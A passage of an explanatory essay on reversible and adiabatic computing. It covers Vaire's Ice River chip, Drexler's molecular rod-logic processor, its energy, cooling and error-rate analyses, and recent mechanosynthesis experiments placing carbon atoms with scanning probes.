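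Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* describes a trapezoidal wave instead of the smooth one that a simple resonator produces. The voltage ramps up, stays level for a while and ramps down again. This wave is both the clock and the power supply. Ordinary chips use amplifiers to carry their clock signals to distant circuits, but amplifiers would waste the energy that Vaire wants to recover, so Ice River distributes the wave through passive wiring.

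Vaire measures success by a recovery factor, which is the energy delivered to the logic in each cycle divided by the energy lost in that cycle. An ordinary chip loses all of it, so its factor is 1. The fraction saved is 1 minus 1 divided by the factor. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarises a report in EE Times, gives two measured factors and one predicted by simulation:

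| Circuit | Recovery factor | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2 | 50% |
| Capacitor array, measured | 1.77 | 44% |
| Adder, measured | 1.41 | 29% |

The adder's result matches the roughly 30 percent saving that Science News reported. The 50 percent figure predates the August test. Three months earlier, Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that initial tests of chip components showed Vaire's technology could halve the electricity needed for many computations. But Clarke, in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, says the figure came from computer simulations and that Vaire was still waiting for its first chip.

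The adder is the more informative of the two measured circuits, because the capacitor array does no computing and mainly shows how well the resonator works with a simple load. According to Quantum Zeitgeist, Vaire compared the resonator's energy loss with that of a standard driver, which switches the voltage abruptly. If both drove the same reversible adder, the result does not show how Ice River would compare with a well-designed ordinary adder, which would need fewer transistors. Earley told Clarke that the engineers had focused on the resonator and deliberately kept the logic simple and unoptimised.

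Ice River ran at 500 MHz on a 22-nanometre manufacturing process, and Vaire wants to reach 1 GHz. Faster ramps lose more energy in the transistors, but a small coil usually stores more energy relative to its losses at higher frequencies, so the slowest speed is not necessarily best for the whole chip.

Boing Boing (2025), quoting IEEE Spectrum, reports that Earley thought a much larger improvement, 4,000-fold, was possible in principle over the next 10 to 15 years. It also reports that Vaire expected a planned resonator with tiny mechanical parts to recover 99.97 percent of the energy. That would cut energy loss by a factor of about 3,300, or 4,000 if the unrounded figure is 99.975 percent. Earley's estimate therefore seems to describe what the resonator would allow if the logic lost almost no energy.

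Earley said a second chip would focus on the logic and aim to compete with ordinary chips on performance, power and area. FirstPrinciples, a science website, gives 2027 or 2028 as the target for a competitive product. In late November 2026, the most recent item in the news list on Vaire's website was from September, and the list included no results from a second chip.

### Why one erased bit costs so much

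Younis recognised that an adiabatic circuit needs a record of each point's value to avoid a sudden flow of charge. Without that record the circuit has to dump the charge, so erasing a bit uses about as much energy as ordinary switching, or a million times the Landauer limit. Engineers sometimes dismiss reversible logic because that limit is far below the energy their chips use, but Thornton argues that this reasoning is wrong for adiabatic circuits.

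Even a few erasures therefore greatly increase the energy loss. Suppose a circuit loses a thousandth of the normal switching energy in most operations, but one operation in a hundred ends with an erasure that loses all of it. The average loss is then 0.011 of the normal energy, so a potential 1,000-fold saving shrinks to about 90-fold.

Avoiding those erasures requires extra lines and uncomputing, which also use energy. Most adiabatic designs also represent each bit with a pair of complementary signals. These circuits charge one signal of each pair in every cycle, whereas an ordinary circuit uses switching energy only when a signal changes. If an ordinary signal changes in only one cycle out of ten, its adiabatic replacement must cut the energy lost per charge by more than a factor of ten to save any energy.

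Thornton's program, RENESIS, converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible adiabatic ones and estimates whether each change is worth the energy it takes. In a test on 19 circuits not used to develop the program, optional improvements helped 15, and the median circuit used 9 percent less energy than the program's default version. Thornton thinks adiabatic logic will suit repetitive calculations better than general-purpose processors.

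### Losses that remain at low speed

Some adiabatic circuits save energy without being fully reversible. In *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026) simulated one such design for a modern manufacturing process. It used as little as about a fifth of the energy of ordinary CMOS, with the best results at lower frequencies and higher supply voltages.

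Running the circuit more slowly could not remove all its losses. The charge returns to the supply through a transistor that switches off when the supply voltage falls below a threshold. Any charge still in the circuit then is trapped and later drains to ground. Lowering the threshold reduces this loss but increases leakage. The simulation also showed that both signals in each complementary pair start to charge before the circuit settles on one, which wastes the energy put into the other.

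Synchronizing signals also takes up space on the chip. A circuit for comparing two 4-bit numbers needed 22 gates, 11 of which were buffers used mainly to delay signals until later stages were ready for them.

### The difficulty of putting a resonator on a chip

According to DeBenedictis, the main obstacle has been the quality of the coils, a problem researchers had identified by 1993. A reversible chip needs about as much energy flowing into its logic as an ordinary one, and saves energy only because most of it returns to the resonator. To replace a 100-watt chip running at 1 GHz, the coils must therefore deliver energy at roughly 100 watts and take most of it back a billion times a second. Large coils lose energy to resistance, and their magnetic fields interfere with each other and nearby wires.

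He proposes using kinetic inductors, superconducting strips that store energy in the motion of their electrons instead of in a magnetic field. They can hold more energy in less space and be placed closer together. He calculates that a single layer would be enough for Horse Ridge, a 4 × 4 millimetre chip that controls quantum computers at 4 K, because the chip uses at most 165 milliwatts and a layer of that size could handle 425. A high-end AI chip would need hundreds of layers.

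Horse Ridge has to be cold anyway, but a chip that now runs at room temperature would need refrigeration. At 4 K, even ideal refrigeration multiplies energy use by 75. DeBenedictis expects low temperatures to allow a supply of 0.4 volts instead of 1 volt, which reduces the switching energy about sixfold. The chip would still need to recover 92 percent of that energy, a recovery factor of 12, to use no more energy than it does at room temperature. At 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, refrigeration multiplies energy use only about fourfold, and DeBenedictis notes that suitable superconductors exist for that temperature too.

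### How far the savings are from the 1990s figures

The table below compares these results with 1990s designs. For charge packets and helical logic, the saving is relative to the 3 × 10^-14 joules that a good 1997 chip lost each time it charged a point in the circuit, and it allows for ideal refrigeration.

| Design | Energy saving | Powers of ten | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice River adder | 1.41-fold | 0.15 | measured |
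| Ice River capacitor array | 1.77-fold | 0.25 | measured |
| Łukowski and colleagues' circuits | about 5-fold | 0.7 | simulated |
| Adiabatic shift register | up to 5.6-fold | 0.75 | measured, without power supply |
| FlatTop | 2,000-fold | 3.3 | calculated |
| Merkle's charge packets | 10 million-fold | 7 | calculated |
| Helical logic | 100 billion-fold | 11 | calculated |

The saving from Ice River's adder would have to grow by another factor of about 1,400 to match the 2,000-fold saving calculated for FlatTop, which used the same basic approach in silicon. If power were the only constraint, the adder's 1.41-fold saving would allow 41 percent more computing, or half a doubling. At the rates Bostrom considered, that is six to nine months of progress. FlatTop's saving would have allowed 11 doublings, or 11 to 16 years of progress.

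Thornton estimates that ordinary switching uses about 3 × 10^-15 joules, and a saving like the adder's would reduce that to 2 × 10^-15. At that level, a cubic centimetre of hardware performing 10^23 operations a second would give off about 200 megawatts, compared with 290 watts at the Landauer limit.

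## How a computer made of molecular rods would work

Drexler's best-known computer design performs logic with sliding rods instead of electricity. Each gate either blocks a rod or lets it move. He developed it in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky supervised, and then in the technical book *Nanosystems* (1992).

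Mechanical computers existed long before Drexler's design. Freitas describes a calculating device that Thomas Fowler built from sliding wooden rods in the 1840s, and Konrad Zuse finished a fully mechanical digital computer, the Z1, in 1938. According to Yasuda, Buskohl and colleagues (2021) in *Mechanical computing*, electronics replaced mechanical computers because electronic parts were easier to shrink and combine in large numbers. Drexler's parts would be about as small as solid parts can get, so this disadvantage would largely disappear.

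### Rods, knobs and interlocks

The basic moving part is a stiff rod about 1 nanometre wide, or only a few atoms across. It slides in a channel inside a solid housing and has knobs along its length. A second rod crosses it at right angles. In one of the first rod's two positions, one of its knobs blocks a knob on the second rod and keeps that rod from moving. In the other position, the second rod is free to slide. Drexler calls this crossing an interlock. It takes up about 16 cubic nanometres, including its share of the housing.

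The simplest gate is an inverter, which Hackaday's *Rod Logic and Graphene* (2015) explains with one input rod and one output rod. When the input rod is pushed in, its knob blocks the output rod. The output rod can move in only when the input rod is out, so the output is always the opposite of the input.

A NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, needs two input rods crossing one output rod. If an input rod slides forward to represent 1 and stays put to represent 0, the designer can place the knobs so that each input rod blocks the output rod until that input rod slides forward. The output rod can move only if both inputs are 1. If a blocked output rod represents 1 and a moved one represents 0, the gate computes NAND. A designer can build any logic function from NAND gates alone.

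These gates differ from electronic ones because an unblocked output rod, though free to move, stays where it is until something pushes or pulls it, as *Rod Logic and Mechanical Computation* points out. Until then it cannot affect the next gate. The computer therefore needs a clock that pulls each set of rods in turn and puts them back before the next calculation.

### One clock cycle

Most of the processor's control circuits would be programmable logic arrays, in which many interlocks share the same rods. An array calculates in three strokes. In the first, the input rods move according to the bits stored in the registers. In the second, the clock pulls the intermediate rods, and each one moves only if no input rod blocks it. In the third, the clock pulls the output rods, and each one moves only if no intermediate rod blocks it.

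For example, an array could calculate A XOR B with two intermediate rods, P and Q. The designer places the knobs so that P can move only when A is 1 and B is 0, and Q can move only when A is 0 and B is 1. If either rod moves, it blocks the output rod. As before, a blocked output rod counts as 1.

| A | B | Rod P | Rod Q | Output rod | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | blocked | blocked | moves | 0 |
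| 0 | 1 | blocked | moves | blocked | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | moves | blocked | blocked | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | blocked | blocked | moves | 0 |

The clock pulls each rod with a spring. If the rod is free, it moves. If it is blocked, the spring stretches instead and returns most of the energy when the clock stops pulling. Drexler's clock consists of drive rods that oscillate continuously, and a flywheel stores energy for them.

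After the output registers record the result, the rods go back in reverse order: output rods, then intermediate rods, then input rods. Each stroke takes 0.1 nanoseconds, so three strokes out and three back take 0.6 nanoseconds, leaving 0.4 nanoseconds of a one-nanosecond cycle for the registers.

The array therefore works like a small retractile cascade, and its NAND gates can lose less energy than the Landauer limit. The processor erases information only when it clears a register.

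### How a register forgets

A register stores its bit as the position of a small sliding part, which Freitas draws as a ball. The ball sits on one side of a barrier for 0 and on the other side for 1. To store a new bit, the register goes through these steps:

1. The barrier drops, and the ball wanders between the two sides under thermal motion.
2. A rod with a spring on the end pushes the ball to the 0 side. This takes work of about kT ln 2, which becomes heat.
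3. If the new bit is 1, an input rod pushes the ball back to the 1 side, compressing the spring. If the new bit is 0, the input rod stays where it is.
4. The barrier rises and traps the ball.
5. The spring rod withdraws and recovers the energy stored in the spring.

Only the reset has an unavoidable cost. Writing a 1 takes work too, but the machine can get that energy back.

Drexler calculated that an interlock would lose about 0.013 zJ per clock cycle, mostly to friction and vibration. Resetting a register takes at least the Landauer limit of 2.9 zJ, over 200 times as much. In a processor with a hundred interlocks for every register, the registers would therefore give off more heat than the interlocks.

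### Checking the sample processor

The first page of *Nanosystems* lists devices that "appear to be both physically possible and practically realizable". One is a computer that performs 10^16 instructions per second per watt. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, could not find an explicit calculation of this figure in the book, but it follows from Drexler's sample processor, which Freitas describes. The processor has a million interlocks, 100,000 logic rods and 10,000 registers, and fits into a cube 400 nanometres on each side. It uses 60 nanowatts and executes about a billion instructions a second, roughly ten times as many as a desktop computer of 1998.

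| Claim in *Nanosystems* | What the sample processor implies |
|---|---|
| Gates of 10^-26 m³ (10 nm³) | 16 nm³ per interlock |
| Gates that lose less than 1 zJ | 0.013 zJ per interlock per cycle |
| 10^16 instructions per second per watt | 1.7 × 10^16 |
| 10^15 MIPS in a compact system | 1.7 × 10^15 MIPS from 100 kilowatts |

MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second, so 10^15 MIPS is 10^21 instructions a second. Each instruction can use up to a million interlocks, so counting interlock operations instead of instructions would make the same machine look up to a million times as fast.

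The volume is plausible because a million interlocks of 16 cubic nanometres each and 10,000 registers of 40 cubic nanometres each would take up about a quarter of the cube, leaving the rest for the clock drive, the flywheel and other parts. Freitas also describes a simpler processor with 2,000 interlocks and 100 registers, about as complex as the first Intel microprocessor of 1971, which would fit into a cube 33 nanometres on each side.

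The power figure is consistent too, but it leaves little room for extra losses:

| Source of heat | Power |
|---|---|
| A million interlocks at 0.013 zJ per cycle | 13 nW |
| 10,000 register resets per cycle at the Landauer limit | 29 nW |
| Everything else | 18 nW |
| Total | 60 nW |

This assumes that the processor resets every register once per cycle. The remaining 18 nanowatts would have to cover the clock drive and any register losses above the Landauer limit.

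Nearly half the heat comes from erasing bits, so making the gates smoother would not help much. Without any friction, the registers would still need 29 nanowatts, so the processor could do at most about twice as much per watt. According to Freitas, Merkle suggested that nearly reversible computing could cut the energy per instruction by a factor of at least 100, but with a slower clock. The processor would have to uncompute most of its intermediate results instead of resetting registers, and run more slowly because the interlocks alone account for over a fifth of the heat.

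### Cooling a cubic centimetre

A cubic centimetre has room for 1.6 × 10^13 of these processors. Together they would give off about 940 kilowatts of heat, roughly nine times the 100 kilowatts that Drexler thought he could remove from that volume.

His cooling system copies the circulation of the blood. Large channels branch repeatedly into smaller ones, so every part of the machine is close to a channel. The coolant is pentane, a light liquid hydrocarbon, which carries tiny capsules of ice as blood carries red cells. The ice absorbs heat as it melts. When capsules make up 40 percent of the fluid, it is 3.6 times as viscous, but each cubic metre can absorb 120 million joules. To remove 100 kilowatts, the pumps would have to push 0.8 litres through the cubic-centimetre machine every second, more than 800 times its volume. Rintamaki found the calculation reasonable. He noted that the machine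 would run at 273 K, where ice melts, although the list on the first page gives 300 K.

With 100 kilowatts of cooling, only 1.7 × 10^12 processors could run at full speed in a cubic centimetre. They would fill about a ninth of that volume and execute 1.7 × 10^21 instructions a second. This is close to the 10^15 MIPS on the first page, so that figure seems to be limited by how much heat the coolant can remove, not by how many processors fit.

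A designer could instead fill the whole cube and slow the clock. If every energy loss above the Landauer limit fell in proportion to the speed, the processors could run at about 180 MHz, and total computing speed would rise by only about 70 percent, even ignoring the space the coolant needs. The gain is small because a slower clock does not reduce the minimum energy needed to reset a register. To use the whole volume well, rod logic would need reversible memory as well as reversible gates.

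### Why Drexler chose a mechanical design

Rod logic is slower than electronics could be at the same scale. Freitas explains that it has to move atomic nuclei, which are thousands of times as heavy as electrons. A push also travels along a diamond rod at roughly the speed of sound, about 10 kilometres a second, while electronic signals can travel close to the speed of light. He expected the fastest mechanical gates to take about 50 picoseconds to switch and thought electronic ones might be 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast.

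Drexler nevertheless left nanoelectronic devices out of *Nanosystems*. Rintamaki, who disliked this choice, says Drexler was wary of them because quantum effects make them hard to model. A rod that slides or stops is much easier to analyse because engineers can estimate its stiffness, mass, friction and thermal motion with fairly ordinary physics.

Drexler called this method theoretical applied science. An appendix to the book discusses how to set upper and lower bounds on what technology can do, and how to have confidence in a design without specifying every detail. Roughly, the argument is that if a design would work, the best possible computer must be at least as good. Even a slow or clumsy design sets a lower bound, and a better one would only raise it. Drexler therefore seldom looked for the best design, and he preferred to reject some things that would work rather than accept some that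 would not.

This is a good way to reason about what is possible, and it answers the complaint that nobody would build a computer out of rods when electronics is faster. But the bound holds only if the design performs as calculated. A safety margin protects against a friction estimate that is somewhat too low, though it may not cover a kind of friction the designer left out.

Rintamaki says that further study of nanomechanical computing found more kinds of friction than Drexler had included, but he does not say how large they are. If, for example, each interlock in the sample processor lost 100 times as much energy as Drexler calculated, the processor would use about 1.35 microwatts instead of 60 nanowatts. Its efficiency would fall to 7 × 10^14 instructions per second per watt, reducing the bound by a factor of 22. Rintamaki suspects that the main advantage of rod logic is its small size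 rather than its speed or efficiency.

He also objects to Drexler's use of continuum models, which treat a part as a piece of uniform elastic material instead of a collection of atoms. Drexler concluded that such models often work very well for mechanical systems when the parts are much larger than atoms. A rod 1 nanometre wide is a borderline case. Drexler adjusted his models for the finite size of atoms, and the book includes computational experiments on rod stiffness, the property that matters most for errors.

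### Thermal noise

Thermal motion constantly stretches, bends and shakes the rods. If a rod stretches far enough, a knob that should block another rod may be out of place when the clock pulls, and the gate produces the wrong output. Drexler's design had an error rate of one in a trillion.

That error rate is too high for a large machine. If it applies to each interlock in each cycle, the sample processor would make about 1,000 errors a second, and the 1.7 × 10^12 processors in a cooled cubic centimetre would together make more than 10^15 a second.

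Merkle (1991), in *Reliability of nanocomputers*, replied that 10^-12 was simply the design objective and that a designer could do much better. The displacements follow a bell curve, so the chance of a large one falls extremely quickly as the parts get stiffer. If k_s is the stiffness of the rod and d is the displacement that causes an error, the error rate is roughly

exp(−k_s d² / 2kT)

An error rate of 10^-12 means that d is about seven times the typical displacement. Doubling the stiffness doubles the exponent, which squares the error rate and reduces it to 10^-24. Merkle suggested several ways to use this:

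| Change | Effect on the exponent | Approximate error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's design | | 10^-12 |
| Rods half as long | 2 times | 10^-24 |
| Cooling from 300 K to 77 K | 3.9 times | 10^-47 |
| Parts twice as large | 8 times | 10^-96 |

The rates in the table come from the formula. Merkle said only that larger parts would give error rates much lower than 10^-24, and that cooling would give rates much lower than 10^-40. Doubling the size has the greatest effect because it doubles the distance d as well as the stiffness. At such low rates, the machine's reliability would depend on other faults, such as radiation damage, rather than on thermal noise.

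The improvements have drawbacks. Parts twice as large take up eight times the volume, and Merkle acknowledged that more reliable gates would be slower and perhaps more complicated. Shorter rods have fewer crossings than those in Drexler's original arrays, which had 16 inputs and 16 outputs, so the processor would need more arrays. Still, halving the length of the rods would lower the error rate to 10^-24, reducing the sample processor's errors from 1,000 a second to about one every 30 years. Thermal noise therefore doesn't seem to make rod logic impossible, though it is a reason to make it somewhat larger or slower.

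### Sticking and static friction

Parts this small might also stick together. Atoms at the surface of bare diamond have unused bonds, so two such surfaces could join permanently if they touched. Drexler's surfaces would therefore be passivated, with hydrogen or another element occupying every spare bond. Two passivated surfaces should not react at ordinary forces and temperatures.

Passivation does not remove static friction, the force needed to start one surface sliding over another. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* answers a critic who raised this problem by noting that designers had known about it for decades. Richard Feynman suggested in 1959 that tiny bearings should run without oil. In 1987 Drexler analysed how a bearing's symmetry affects its static friction, and he returned to the question in *Nanosystems*. If the atoms on one surface do not line up with those on the other, some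 move up a bump while others move down one, and the forces mostly cancel.

Passivated surfaces still attract each other weakly through van der Waals forces, which act between all molecules at short range. These forces pull on two knobs each time they approach and separate. The effect can be calculated and need not stop the machine, but it adds to the energy that the clock has to supply and then recover. The designers had considered sticking but had not measured it, because that would require making the parts.

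### Computing with links and rotary joints

Merkle, Freitas and colleagues later described a design with no sliding contact in *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (2018). It uses only stiff bars and the pivots that connect them. In a molecular version, the bars could be carbon nanotubes or similar structures, and each pivot could be a single chemical bond that allows rotation.

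The basic component is a lock. It contains two parallelograms, each with a fixed base and two side bars of equal length, so that it can stand upright to represent 0 or lean to represent 1. A connecting bar joins the two parallelograms. At the start, the connecting bar is parallel to all the side bars, and either parallelogram can lean. Once one leans, the connecting bar tilts with it and is no longer parallel to the other's side bars, so the other parallelogram jams. The two parallelograms can therefore never both be 1.

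The other component is a balance, a bar with pivots at its centre and at both ends. Each end connects to a lock. The data jam one of the two locks, and the clock then pushes the centre of the balance. Only the end connected to the free lock can move, so it transmits the push. Merkle and colleagues combine locks and balances to design all the standard gates, a reversible Fredkin gate and an eight-bit adder.

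Memory is harder for a mechanical computer because a memory cell has to keep its value after its input changes. Most earlier designs used clutches or similar parts to disconnect the cell. Merkle and colleagues keep everything connected and use a clock with four overlapping phases. Each cell copies the bit from the previous cell before that cell resets. The bit moves along a row of four cells, and at least one of them always holds it. The locks also prevent forces from travelling further than two cells, so a large machine would not need a huge force to start it.

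Merkle and colleagues calculate that each joint would lose 2.4 × 10^-27 joules per operation at 100 MHz, and a whole lock about ten times as much, or 0.000024 zJ. This is around 500 times less than the loss in Drexler's interlock, though at a tenth of the clock speed. Only a reversible computer could benefit from such low friction, because erasing one bit at room temperature would release as much heat as 120,000 lock operations.

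The molecular version of the lock also occupies almost 400 times the volume of an interlock. It has 120,695 atoms and measures about 27 by 32 by 7 nanometres, so only about 10,000 would fit in the 400-nanometre cube that holds Drexler's entire processor.

*Turing complete mechanical processor via automated nonlinear system design* (2019) criticises recent mechanical logic, including this work, arguing that most of it is limited to trivial computations and has no straightforward path to larger systems. Merkle and colleagues do explain on paper how to connect many cells, but they had not built a working system. Other designers have looked for simpler timing. *Helical latch for scalable Boolean logic operations* describes a rotating disc that produces its output once per turn, with different sectors handling different bits. Like Drexler, its designers analysed the device with a continuum model.

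### The energy of starting and stopping

Seet objects that friction in the joints is not the main loss in the link design. The bars start and stop in every cycle, and the machine has to recover their kinetic energy each time. The parts are heavy because Merkle and colleagues seem to have spaced them far enough apart to make van der Waals forces negligible. Seet puts the kinetic energy several orders of magnitude above kT and concludes that failing to recover it would waste far more than kT per cycle.

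Merkle and colleagues' figures for a single lock suggest a smaller number. They assume that half of the lock's mass, or 9 × 10^-22 kilograms, moves at up to 6.3 metres a second, which gives a peak kinetic energy of 18 zJ, or about 4 kT. A complete gate contains several locks, so its total would be higher, but probably not by several orders of magnitude.

Even so, the objection is important. Springs could store the energy and return it, but not perfectly. Engineers describe the quality of a vibrating part by its Q factor, which is the energy it holds divided by the energy it loses in each radian of its motion (there are 2π radians in a full cycle). Seet cites values of 1,000 to 10,000 for the vibrating arm of an atomic force microscope in a very good vacuum, and about 100 in air, and expects a logic gate to do worse. For a lock with 18 zJ of kinetic energy, the losses would be:

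| Q factor | Loss per cycle | Compared with joint friction |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.011 zJ | about 500 times |
| 1,000 | 0.11 zJ | about 5,000 times |
| 100 | 1.1 zJ | about 50,000 times |

At best, then, the link design would lose about as much energy per lock as Drexler's interlock. That loss would still be below the Landauer limit for any Q factor above about 40. Kinetic energy grows with the square of the speed, so a faster clock would make the loss much larger.

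### What simulations can show

Seet's own design avoids the problem by making the moving parts so light that their kinetic energy stays close to what thermal motion would give them. The parts cannot coast into position, because thermal motion would knock them off course, so every step has to end in a stable position, with an energy barrier high enough to stop the gate slipping into a wrong state. The parts also pass so close to each other that drag between them becomes the main source of energy loss.

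Seet tested the design with a simulator that treats each group of atoms as a single rigid body. The simulator applies random kicks and drag to these bodies to imitate their surroundings at a chosen temperature. He first checked that erasing a bit in the simulation released the amount of heat that Landauer's principle requires. He then simulated a NAND gate, which made few errors even at raised temperatures and lost less energy the more slowly he ran it. By connecting gates while preserving their inputs, he built reversible circuits, including a half-adder, which adds two bits.

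Seet also studied pipelining, in which a circuit starts a new calculation before it has finished clearing the last one. Ordinary processors do this to increase their output. In a reversible circuit, pipelining can overwrite information needed for uncomputing, but he found that it could still be efficient under certain conditions.

These simulations are stronger evidence than a diagram of a gate, because a simulated part has to reach the right place despite thermal motion and the forces from its neighbours, while an abstract model might just assume that it does. Simulations can reveal a gate that jams or slips, and test whether the energy loss falls towards zero at low speeds.

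These simulations are weaker evidence about how much energy a real device would lose at a particular speed, because that loss depends on drag, which is partly an assumption in this kind of simulation. A rigid body cannot bend or carry vibrations through its interior, so the program leaves out some of the losses that Drexler tried to calculate. It also cannot show a chemical bond breaking or two surfaces reacting.

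More detailed methods calculate how the electrons in a molecule behave, but they are too slow for a whole processor and are also approximations. *Design Of A Molecular Field Effect Transistor (mFET)*, a commentary on a simulated molecular device, warns that the world each of these methods describes "is not our reality". It suggests screening many designs with a fast method and checking the best with a more accurate one, but admits that the fast method may reject a design that would have worked better. Even the most accurate calculation would not show whether anyone could make the parts for rod logic, and Seet says that chemists cannot yet make his gates efficiently.

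## Why no one has built a molecular mechanical computer

A rod-logic computer needs parts that only an assembler could make. To make the rods stiff enough, Drexler chose diamond-like materials, in which strong bonds connect the atoms in all three dimensions. Lithography cannot place single atoms, and chemists have no general way to join thousands of atoms into a stiff solid of any chosen shape.

One assembler would not be enough to build anything large. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes Drexler's design for an assembler arm as performing about a million operations a second. A solid block of diamond the size of his sample processor contains about 11 billion atoms. If each operation added two carbon atoms, the arm would take about an hour and a half to build that block, but nearly three billion years to build a solid cubic centimetre. *Molecular Nanotechnology*, a white paper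 from Zyvex Labs, a company that set out to build an assembler, says a single device would need "geological time" to make anything visible.

Drexler's solution was a factory weighing about a kilogram, in which the smallest machines make blocks up to a micrometre across and progressively larger machines join them, in ten stages. It would make a kilogram of products in about an hour. If it could make all its own parts, it could also copy itself in that time. If each device handled two atoms per operation and performed a million operations a second, the factory would need about 7 × 10^15 devices working at once.

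### Two ways to start

Drexler's first route to this machinery began with proteins. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, set out a series of stages:

1. Engineers learn to design proteins that fold into predictable shapes.
2. The proteins assemble themselves into machines, as more than 50 proteins do in the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes new proteins.
3. These machines hold reactive molecules in position and join them at chosen sites, as enzymes do.
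4. They build a second generation of machines from compact solids with bonds in three dimensions. These no longer need water, so they can work in a vacuum and handle fragments that would react with water at once.

Rod logic would become possible only at the fourth stage.

In 1981 chemists could not predict how a natural protein would fold, which seemed to rule out the first stage. Drexler replied that engineers needed only some proteins that fold predictably. There are about 10^1300 possible sequences for a protein of 1,000 amino acids. Even if only one in 10^700 folded predictably, engineers would have 10^600 to choose from. He also noted that evolution does not favour proteins whose folding is easy to predict, so natural ones are unusually hard to predict.

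The other route starts with a scanning probe microscope, which moves a fine tip over a surface and can push or pick up single atoms. It skips the protein stages and builds with stiff materials from the beginning. Zyvex expected the first assembler made by a method like this to be crude and useful mainly for helping to build a better one. Rintamaki divides this route into five steps: mechanosynthesis of any kind, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and an object large enough to see. The assembler arm described in *Nanosystems* has about 4 million atoms.

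Drexler told Open Philanthropy that he preferred the protein route, or similar routes using molecules that organise themselves. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who has worked on mechanosynthesis, was more enthusiastic about the microscope route.

### What microscopes have built

| Year | Experiment | Materials | Temperature | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Moving atoms across a surface | xenon on nickel | 4 K | 35 atoms |
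| 2003 | Picking up atoms and putting them down | silicon | 78 K | single atoms |
| 2016 | Rewritable memory | chlorine on copper | 77 K | 1 kilobyte |
| 2026 | Adding pairs of carbon atoms | hydrogen-coated silicon | 4 K | 18 carbon atoms |
| 2026 | Removing atoms in a pattern | bare silicon | 77 K | about 10 atoms |

In the 1990 experiment, Don Eigler's team at IBM spelled out the company's name with xenon atoms on nickel. This showed that a microscope could put atoms in chosen places, but xenon hardly reacts with anything, so the atoms were only resting on the nickel. The 2003 experiment was closer to what an assembler would have to do. A Japanese group used an atomic force microscope, which senses the force between its tip and the surface, to pull individual silicon atoms out of a crystal and put them back. To do this, the group used mechanical force to break and make the strong chemical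 bonds between silicon atoms and their neighbours.

The 2016 memory is much larger. Researchers in Delft stored about 8,000 bits in the positions of gaps in a single layer of chlorine atoms. However, they did not need to build upwards, and the pattern of gaps has no moving parts.

Rintamaki describes the years after 2003 as something of a dark age for experiments on mechanosynthesis. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle published a theoretical study of the smallest set of tools needed to build diamond, but when Rintamaki reviewed the field in 2024, he knew of no published experiment that directly followed it up. The US Department of Energy described a project to make atomically sharp microscope tips using mechanosynthesis, but Rintamaki had seen no progress from that either.

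The most important recent results come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) introduced the company's method. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally has a sharp metal tip and measures the tiny current between the tip and the surface below. The tip is an unreliable chemical tool because nobody knows exactly how the atoms at its end are arranged, and they can move during an experiment.

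CBN reversed the arrangement. It moves a chip with a flat silicon surface and builds on that surface. The tools are molecules standing on a second silicon surface that faces the chip. Each has three legs, a rigid cage like a tiny piece of diamond, a germanium atom at the top of the cage, and two carbon atoms attached to the germanium. An iodine atom caps the carbon until the researchers need it. Chemists make the tools, so they all have the same structure.

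Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used these tools to add carbon:

1. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the coated silicon, leaving two reactive sites.
2. They used a voltage to knock the iodine off a tool, exposing its carbon.
3. They lined up the tool with the site and switched off the voltage, so that only mechanical force would drive the reaction.
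4. They brought the surfaces together, going 0.05 nanometres closer on each attempt and taking an image in between, until the carbon bonded to the silicon.
5. They pulled the surfaces apart. The bond between germanium and carbon broke, leaving the two carbon atoms on the chip.

By repeating this with fresh tools, they placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. They could also add a second pair to the first, making a chain of four. One sequence built two such chains side by side:

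| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| One pair extended to a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| The other pair extended | 27 of 32 | 84% |

At these rates, all four steps would succeed about 70 percent of the time, yielding a product with eight carbon atoms. One of Drexler's interlocks would have up to 2,800 if it were as dense as diamond, and placing them two at a time would take 1,400 operations. An even chance of building the interlock without a mistake would require a failure rate of about one in 2,000 operations, and the whole sample processor would require about one in 8 billion. Drexler thought that one in a trillion was achievable.

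A builder who can find and correct mistakes does not need such low error rates. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example. An operation to remove silicon atoms left a loose atom on the surface, which the researchers saw in the next image and removed with another tool. Checking by microscope after every step would be far too slow for billions of atoms, though automation might help. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules.

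The CBN experiments are the best evidence so far that mechanosynthesis can build with carbon, but they all come from one company, which has filed patents on the work and does not publish the underlying data. The longest continuous carbon structure is a chain of four atoms lying on a surface, and each tool is used up when it delivers its carbon. Cowie and colleagues say that building extended structures upwards from a surface with a scanning probe "remains a key challenge". Physics World's *Electron beams rearrange atoms in a 3D crystal* (2026) describes a way to move columns of atoms inside a solid, but the method rearranges an existing crystal and uses electrons instead of mechanical tools.

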